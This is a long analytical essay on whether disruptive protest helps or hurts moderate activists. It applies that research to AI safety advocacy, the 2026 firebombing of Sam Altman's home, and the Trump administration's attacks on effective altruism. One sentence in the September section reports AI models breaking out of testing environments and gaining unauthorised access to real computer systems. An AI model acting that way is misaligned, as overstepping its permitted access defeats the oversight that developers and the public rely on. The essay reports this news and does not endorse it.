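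In *Radical Flank Effects*, Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term, writes that whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. A group can therefore become "moderate" without changing. According to a Southern Changes review of his work, some of the civil rights organisations Haines classed as moderate had once been the radicals.

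### How radicals can help or hurt moderates

Radicals can make moderates look more reasonable by contrast. Someone who has just read about activists smashing windows may think better of a group that only writes to ministers. Radicals also attract attention to an issue, which moderates can use to promote their own proposals. For example, a small protest that stops traffic may get an issue into the news when a large, orderly march does not.

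Disruption can also put pressure on people in power. A company that loses money every day its gates stay blocked has a reason to settle, and will usually prefer to settle with the moderates. This pressure can work even if the public dislikes everyone involved, so opinion polls are a poor way to detect it.

The main danger of radical tactics is that people stop identifying with the movement. People tend to support groups whose members seem similar to themselves, and most people do not see themselves as the sort who throw stones. If they do not distinguish the moderates from the radicals, the moderates lose support too. In experiments by Chou and colleagues, distrust spread in the same way between people who shared a group label.

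### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines published the classic study in 1984 and later expanded it into a book. He compared the incomes of seven American civil rights organisations, from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical. As black activism became more radical in the 1960s, the moderate organisations received more money from outside supporters. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites this finding in defence of disruptive climate protest. Corporations, foundations and the federal government became more important as donors. Haines thought that part of the business elite wanted to reduce unrest in the cities by meeting demands it found acceptable, which sounds more like a response to bargaining pressure than a change in its views.

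The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Haines acknowledged gaps in the income figures, and we can't observe the same decade without radicals for comparison. Civil rights was also the biggest domestic issue of the 1960s, so donations might have risen anyway. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that cause and effect may run the other way. A group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate competitor is gaining public attention and support.

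### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem by running two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans, split equally between Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. The researchers randomly varied the first group's aims and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to the use of animals for food. Its members either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. All participants then read the same description of the second group, a moderate one that demonstrated peacefully against cruelty.

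The second experiment had the same design, with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year instead of phasing out some uses over 15 years. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was as follows:

| What participants had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
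|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, averaged over both agendas. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

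In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. A radical agenda lowered the group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and did not measurably increase support for the moderates.

Radical tactics also seem to have helped moderates less when the radicals had a radical agenda. In the climate experiment, the gain was 5.1 points when the radicals' agenda was moderate and 2.6 when it was radical. In the animal rights experiment, the gain almost disappeared with a radical agenda. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this could be chance. But real radical groups usually combine extreme demands with extreme tactics, so the average effect may overstate how much they help moderates.

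Participants who had read about radical tactics rated the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, as the contrast explanation predicts. Simpson and colleagues measured these perceptions but did not vary them, so supporting the moderates may have led participants to identify with them, rather than the reverse. The researchers also acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. In real life weeks may pass, and by then the radicals' bad reputation may have spread to the whole movement.

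Nobody in these experiments tried to link the moderates to the radicals. If opponents convince the public that the two are one group, Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink and perhaps become a loss. There was a hint of this in the climate data. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants assuming that other people supported the moderates. Once the researchers statistically removed that part, radical tactics lowered support for them.

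Radical tactics made the moderate group more popular but had no measurable effect on whether people planned to eat less meat or supported climate policies. That matters for legislation, because a bill needs people to support its contents, and a slightly better opinion of the organisation promoting it may not be enough.

### The activist's dilemma

Two of the same researchers had already measured how extreme protest affects support for the movement that uses it. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments and preregistered three of them, publishing the plans in advance. The participants, 3,399 by Psyciencia's count, read about or watched protests by animal rights, anti-Trump, anti-abortion and other activists, some of whom blocked highways or vandalised property. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the movement. This was true even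 of natural sympathisers, according to the University of Toronto's summary, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020).

Participants considered extreme protests immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the protesters and identified with them less, so they supported them less. In five of the six experiments, this reaction also reduced support for the movement's central cause. But the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions, so activists may have to give up some public support to gain these benefits.

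These results are compatible with the positive effect Simpson and colleagues found, because a protest can damage the group that holds it and still help a different group. The findings about the cause are harder to reconcile, because Feinberg and colleagues found some damage to it and Simpson and colleagues found none.

Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) warns against relying on experiments like these. Participants typically read one neutral description of a protest, whereas people hear about real protests repeatedly through newspapers, friends and social media. The fund has an interest in this conclusion because it has helped pay for many small groups that use disruptive tactics. But *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) also notes that studies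 that found harm mostly used fictional groups in a laboratory, while studies of real groups more often found no effect or a benefit. People may be most annoyed by a disruptive group when they first hear of it.

### Violent flanks

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had participants read a fake newspaper article about a protest that was entirely nonviolent, nonviolent with a radical flank, or violent. One experiment, with 485 people in Britain, was about a university cutting its sustainable catering, and the other, with 455 Americans, was about fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in Britain, but in the United States it lowered support for the radicals instead. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics, so violence may have the most effect on the people whose support a movement most needs to keep.

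Simpson and colleagues cite historical research by Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock that found no evidence that armed groups helped the mass nonviolent campaigns they fought alongside. They also cite Omar Wasow's study of black-led protests in the 1960s as evidence that violence and property destruction reduce support for the people who use them. Climate Emergency Fund cites the same study to show that protesters can direct media and public attention.

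The main exception is a study of protests against the Vietnam War, also cited by Climate Emergency Fund. Doug McAdam and Yang Su found that disruptive protests, which often involved violence or property damage, made Congress vote on the war less often, but more in favour of peace. Large demonstrations led to more votes on the war, but the results were no better for peace. If they are right, disruption worked by putting pressure on legislators, even though experiments suggest it would have made the protesters unpopular.

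### The Just Stop Oil motorway study

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In November 2022 its members spent five days blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) used the blockade to look for a radical flank effect outside the laboratory. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the blockade began, and surveyed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November.

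According to Climate Emergency Fund, the version of the study published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 found that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. An earlier version gave 50.3% and 52.9%. YouGov questioned the same people twice, which made the survey more sensitive. With two separate samples of 1,415, a rise of 3.3 points would have been within the margin of error of about 3.7 points.

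However, the study had no control group, so it cannot show that the blockade caused the rise. The United Nations climate summit in Egypt opened the day before the blockade and ended on 20 November, and news about it could have improved people's opinion of an environmental charity. Answering the first survey may have made some people pay more attention to Friends of the Earth. The 326 people who dropped out may also have reacted differently from those who stayed.

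Social Change Lab, the research group behind the study, wrote in Big Issue that knowing about a Just Stop Oil protest increased people's support for Friends of the Earth. The study's design doesn't establish that causal claim, because people who became more aware of the protests may have been reading more environmental news, including news about Friends of the Earth. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) concludes that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

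There is better evidence that the public could dislike Just Stop Oil without turning against its demands. Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each before, during and after an earlier wave of protests in April 2022. Only 18% of respondents supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but average support for the group's goals was almost unchanged, at 4.61 out of 7 before and 4.67 after. These surveys had no control group either, and the war in Ukraine dominated the news at the time.

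### A trial with real news articles

A newer trial used both real protests and a control group. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Clara Vandeweerdt and a colleague collected every article in the mainstream British press about a disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025. They drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a higher chance of selection, and showed each one to about 26 people. They compared the views of these 2,573 readers with those of 649 people who had not read an article.

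In the preliminary results, readers were 13% more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems. Support for three environmental policies, such as ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, rose by 3%. The share who agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" fell by 5%. Concern about climate change and willingness to act on it did not measurably change.

Vandeweerdt and her colleague do not specify whether these changes are in percentage points or relative to the baseline, and the difference is large:

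| | Baseline | After reading, if changes are in points | After reading, if changes are relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem | 13% | 26% | 14.7% |
| Supported the policies | 47% | 50% | 48.4% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | 49% | 51.3% |

The three changes are more likely to be in percentage points than relative. With 649 people in the control group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of three to four points, too wide to detect any of the changes if they were relative. Even a three-point rise in policy support is slightly too small to detect without some adjustment, such as for people's politics. The researchers report all three results as outside the margin of error, so they presumably made such an adjustment, but the rise in policy support is the least secure of the three.

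The trial fits the activist's dilemma quite well, since readers thought more about the environment but were less willing to call themselves environmentalists. Vandeweerdt and her colleague lean towards calling the protests beneficial overall, because they think policy support matters more directly. When they asked twelve colleagues, six agreed, one thought the weaker identification as environmentalists mattered more, and five thought the question too uncertain to answer. The trial measured people's views just after they read one article, so nobody knows whether the effects add up or fade.

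### Backlash against the protesters or against the cause

Other recent experiments differ on how far the backlash spreads. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted a building. They considered the disruptive activists more immoral and supported them less. In the British experiment, however, the disruptive protest raised concern about climate change and willingness to act, and did not reduce support for the wider climate movement.

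Nylund suggests that climate change is now so widely recognised that people can dislike a protest without doubting the problem. It made no difference whether the protesters targeted a fossil fuel company or ordinary shoppers, perhaps because participants did not blame the company's employees for climate change.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports the opposite, that extreme tactics reduce support for both the movement and policies to limit climate change. Vandeweerdt's research in Denmark may help explain the disagreement. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), she found that people who saw activists block a road to protest against new motorways became more likely to support the motorways, but also tended to rank climate change as a more important problem. A protest may therefore raise interest in an issue while reducing support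 for the policy the protesters want.

A news outlet's political leaning can also change the direction of the effect. Mayrhofer and colleagues studied 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments on two climate groups, the moderate Fridays for Future and the more disruptive Last Generation. They used a language model to rate how favourable each comment was to Fridays for Future. For every ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. For every ten extra articles about Fridays for Future itself, the odds fell by 10% at left-leaning outlets and rose by 4% at right-leaning ones.

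None of these gains lasted. Over longer periods, heavy coverage of Last Generation was linked to slower growth in support for Fridays for Future among left-leaning commenters. Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect among Americans did not differ by party. People who comment on news articles are unusually engaged, so the German results may exaggerate the division among ordinary readers but may be a fair guide to activists and political staff.

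### Whether the results apply to AI

The results can only carry over to AI safety if people see a difference between its moderates and its radicals. At present, most of the visible differences are in their demands. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, while the sponsors of SB 53 wanted companies to publish safety plans, but both groups mainly write, speak and lobby. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands without radical tactics had no measurable effect on support for the moderates, which is evidence against the idea that calling for a ban makes a disclosure law look modest. Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI might provide a sharper contrast, but only for people who can tell them apart from the lobbyists.

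Opponents have good reason to blur the difference between moderates and radicals. Berglund and colleagues describe how the British government and right-leaning newspapers tried to connect Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party. They also found the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles on the group over two years. Opponents use "doomer" in a similar way in American AI policy, and Nvidia applied it to a bill about chip exports. AI safety groups are easy to lump together because many share funders and former colleagues. Moderates can try to separate themselves by criticising radical tactics in public. Simpson and colleagues expect this would strengthen the contrast, but they did not test it.

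How well people already know the cause also matters. If Nylund is right, being disliked does climate activists little harm because almost everyone has heard of climate change and has an opinion about it. Most people have heard of AI too, but existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about it in the Seismic Foundation's research. A disruptive protest might be many people's introduction to the idea, and they could easily dismiss it along with the protesters. But a little-known cause also gains more from attention. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a little-known movement might begin with more extreme actions and become more moderate later. Social Change Lab likewise thought its April 2022 surveys found little change partly because British concern about climate change was already high.

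Almost all these studies measured public opinion, but legislators and their staff decide whether an AI bill passes. In one experiment that Climate Emergency Fund summarises, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians invented news stories about protests. They found that the politicians moved towards the protesters' position, whatever their own politics. The size of the protest and the unity of its message mattered most. AI safety advocates would struggle to achieve either, since they disagree about whether to regulate frontier models, pause their development or ban them.

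Nonviolence is probably the most important condition, though some of the radicals who helped moderates in the studies by Simpson and colleagues threw stones at cars or advocated violence against farmers. But participants did not read about anyone being seriously hurt, and the invented groups had no history that could connect the moderates to the radicals. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to an event such as the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, where the target was a real person and opponents could search for real links between the suspect and the movement.

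## The attack on Sam Altman's home, April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about human extinction from AI and had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a protest group. Within days, a White House adviser and others in the technology industry were blaming AI safety advocates in general. Some advocates predicted, without data, that the violence would badly damage their cause. The politics of the following months showed little sign of a collapse in support.

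### The allegations and the criminal case

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty and had not been tried as of July 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the federal charges, is the most detailed account of the night. Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate but injuring nobody. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document on him.

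The document is the main evidence of a motive. According to Villalobos, the first part, "Your Last Warning", stated that Moreno-Gama had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that anyone who urges others to kill must "lead by example". It listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

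State prosecutors brought eight charges against the suspect, including two counts of attempted murder. The two federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reported that in May a state judge, Kenneth Wine, refused to release him before trial, citing clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a conviction. At another hearing on 8 July, the court scheduled the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

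It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. Police thought she might be an accomplice, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The defense and prosecution disagree about how much his beliefs explain the attack. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. She accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into an attempted murder case to win a billionaire's support and score political points, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in April that there was no evidence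 of mental illness and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill. Both explanations could be partly right, since someone who is psychotic can still take his ideas from a book or a forum.

Two days after the firebombing, a passenger in a car fired a single shot as it passed Altman's property, according to investigators cited by SFist (2026). The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) announced two arrests for negligent discharge of a gun, and mentioned neither Altman nor a motive. The shooting is therefore poor evidence of violence against AI companies, though many people treated it as a second attack on Altman.

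### PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with two protest groups that outsiders easily confuse. PauseAI wants to halt the development of dangerous frontier models until people can make them safe. It holds legal demonstrations, organises petitions and lobbies politicians. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US.

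Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and is willing to break the law nonviolently. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after leaving PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out," because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Stop AI then protested at OpenAI's offices, and in December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from the offices.

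Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. In November 2025 callers told police that he was threatening to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", and the company told employees to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

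The lockdown is relevant to the reaction in April because critics could already point to a threat from a founder of a protest group when a second young man turned up at the same company. The lockdown also came from a split over nonviolence, which suggests that the group's rule against violence constrained members enough for someone to want to drop it.

Neither group seems to have had much to do with Moreno-Gama. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said none contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had attended no events and had no role in the organisation. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". This sounds like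 a threat in light of the attack, but people also write such things before peaceful actions such as petition drives.

His contact with Stop AI was briefer. The group says he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" When someone told him yes, he stopped posting. If that account is accurate, the rule kept talk of violence off the forum but did not prevent the attack.

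### Who blamed the safety movement

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" needed to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). This was the most politically important of the accusations because Krishnan could influence AI policy.

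Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, made the longest case that AI doomerism led to the attack. His article *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* calls it the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology with more than $1 billion behind it. He argues that donors fund apocalyptic warnings, newspapers repeat them because they attract readers, and politicians make them respectable. Eventually, in his account, a young man who believes that AI will kill everyone concludes that killing its developers is self-defence. Tan had mocked effective altruism (EA) during the fight over SB 1047, but this article does not mention EA. It criticises "doomers", PauseAI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

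According to Tan, Moreno-Gama recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on PauseAI's server, and wrote in January that extinction was "nearly certain". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reported that he also used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. These posts and the document police say they found tie him much more closely to the movement's ideas than to any of its organisations.

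Tan overstates Moreno-Gama's link to PauseAI. He calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI "member" with six "community roles", while PauseAI says Moreno-Gama had no role. They may mean different things by "role", which on Discord can be just a label on a user's profile. Tan also writes that PauseAI deleted Moreno-Gama's messages after the attack. PauseAI says that a moderator began deleting them, as is usual after a ban, but that the group stopped the deletion once it realised investigators might need the messages. More seriously, Tan alleges that moderators had earlier deleted another user's complaint about violent talk instead of acting on it. PauseAI does not address this in its statement.

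He also leaves out context when he writes that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers". Yudkowsky had proposed that governments be willing to use force against data centres that broke an international agreement. That policy is alarming, but it is for states enforcing a treaty and does not license an individual to carry out a petrol bomb attack.

A stronger version of the accusation, which does not depend on who belonged to which group, came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose map of AI safety funders David Sacks had used. She told Goldman that Elmore "never" advocates violence, but that apocalyptic rhetoric can still radicalise "young, anxious followers". This is a difficult problem for advocates who sincerely believe extinction is likely, because they can hardly warn people without frightening some of them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University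 of Bath, disagreed about where to put the blame. He distinguished between people who attack technology violently and those who want it regulated or paused, and warned that ignoring their concerns could breed more resentment.

Several people pointed out in reply to Krishnan that AI companies use frightening language too. If talk of extinction is incitement, the accusation also applies to Altman, who was giving such warnings before he co-founded OpenAI.

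Altman did not blame the safety movement in his blog post that day. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). Jenkins likewise criticised "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side.

### Condemnation and distancing

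The movement condemned the attack quickly and unambiguously. On the day it happened, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI also condemned it, and PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama from its server. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the idea that the safety community was to blame but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that preventing radicalisation "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". He was the only one of them to concede that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as justifying extreme action.

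Tan thinks the movement objects to violence only because it would not work. He cites Yudkowsky, who was asked why he did not attack data centres himself and replied that doing so would not stop AI. Tan's description fits that answer but is wrong about the movement, at least in the case of the blogger TheZvi, who wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

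Safety groups had also distanced themselves from violent language before April. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, parted with John Sherman, a podcast host who had become its spokesman, over his talk of burning down AI labs. Giving up someone it had chosen to speak to the public was a bigger sacrifice than issuing a statement after an attack. But critics still used the remark. Tan quotes the Center's "national spokesperson" as saying people should "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down", without naming Sherman or mentioning his departure.

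PauseAI had expelled Stop AI's founders over tactics well before either group was in the news for violence, but Elmore still spent the week of the attack answering questions about a man she had never worked with. Separating from radicals in advance is probably still worthwhile, if only because a reporter who checks will find out about it, though readers of a hostile article will not.

### Whether the attack hurt the cause

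TheZvi gave the clearest prediction of a negative flank effect, writing of violence that "Nothing hurts your cause more". Research on violent flanks in other movements makes this plausible. PauseAI's statement points to a possible positive effect instead, though PauseAI did not put it in those terms. It argued that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". A legislator who accepts this may see a group that applies for protest permits as more moderate than it seemed in March, even if its demands have not changed.

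The attack affected how people described the movement and took up the time of people working in it. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke. She answered questions about the attack when she landed, and felt "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with it. Neither said that a politician had cancelled a meeting or a donor had withdrawn money, which would be much better evidence of a flank effect.

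An ordinary opinion poll could easily miss any effect of the attack on public support for stricter AI rules. Suppose that a fifth of adults heard the attack linked to AI safety advocates, and that one in ten of those people stopped supporting stricter rules as a result. Support would fall by two percentage points, but the margin of error for the change between separate samples of 1,000 people before and after the attack would be more than four points. Even a larger fall would be difficult to attribute to the attack, because *The New Yorker* had published a critical investigation of Altman days earlier, which could have increased support.

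Alex Bores, the best-known AI safety candidate, was running for Congress when the attack happened. He gained 24 points between the March poll and the June primary, which would be surprising if there had been a severe public backlash against AI safety, though advertising may have offset some damage. In September, a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, a more drastic measure than PauseAI demands, reached the Senate.

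A comparable case comes from the opposition to data centres. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre in his district, while his eight-year-old son was inside. Gibson found a note reading "No data centers", although police had not announced a motive. Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Seven months after the shooting, voters rejected data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures on them. Most of those voters had probably never heard of Gibson, but any harm the violence did to the cause was too small to lose it many votes.

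## The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, 2026

Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism (EA) by name in February 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, and again in September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Few earlier critics of the movement had as much power over AI policy. Yet two weeks after President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with him. Most Americans polled that month said they were worried about AI. The attacks may still have had an effect, because AI incidents and the companies' own warnings were pushing opinion and policy in the other direction at the same time and could have masked it.

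### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum at a meeting on 24 February, with a deadline of 5:01 p.m. that Friday, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Amodei refused, Hegseth could declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and make military contractors cut ties with it. The government normally reserves that label for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

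Amodei refused. The Pentagon's top research and technology official then called him "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and blamed "Leftwing nut jobs" at the company, Breaking Defense reported. Hegseth announced the designation the same day in a statement reproduced in *Department of War*, a post on EA's online forum. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism", but did not explain what the movement had to do with the contract.

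Hegseth would probably have punished Anthropic even if it had no EA ties, because he objected to a contractor wanting to limit what the military could do with its product. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of EA who had attacked the EA backers of SB 1047 and later advised Trump on AI, also thought Hegseth had gone too far. He said of the threats, "It doesn't make any sense" (remarks to Politico, quoted in The Daily Beast, 2026).

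Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth's supply chain risk designation rested on two laws, AEI explained. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

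On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks. Neither judge's reported reasoning depends on EA.

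Readers of the forum post disagreed about how to respond. One commenter warned that EA "has a PR problem with basically half the American political spectrum" and argued that AI alignment did not have to divide effective altruists from Trump's supporters. Another said they had "never been more proud" to be part of the movement.

### The September campaign

Two alarming announcements preceded the September campaign. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed during the summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The post had over 115 million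 views by the next day.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, two months short of receiving his first shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had little to gain financially from criticising both companies. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

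Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development that month. Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The robots will not be taking over", and added, "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

Trump's officials attacked EA. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, repeated his 2025 charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In the remarks Scribner quotes, Trump attacked the fear of AI but did not mention EA.

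Nolan and Forlini interpret the campaign as an attempt to use culture-war rhetoric to discredit public anxiety about AI before Congress could legislate in response. In a 2024 survey on EA's forum, 70% of members leaned left, 75% were white and 69% were male. EA was a convenient target because officials could present it to Republicans as aligned with their political opponents, though most voters were unfamiliar with it.

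The following week a memo on EA began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". He also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, and named Amodei among the people who had built EA's network. A source close to the administration called Amodei "the embodiment of an ideology" opposed to Trump's agenda.

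There was also some evidence that Amodei's reputation had reduced his access to the president. Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between the two, and White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump, a senior official told Curi and Caputo. But the official did not mention EA, and White House staff also disliked the number of Democrats and former Biden officials at Anthropic. If the contract dispute had already begun, it alone could have made a meeting awkward.

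### The claims about Anthropic

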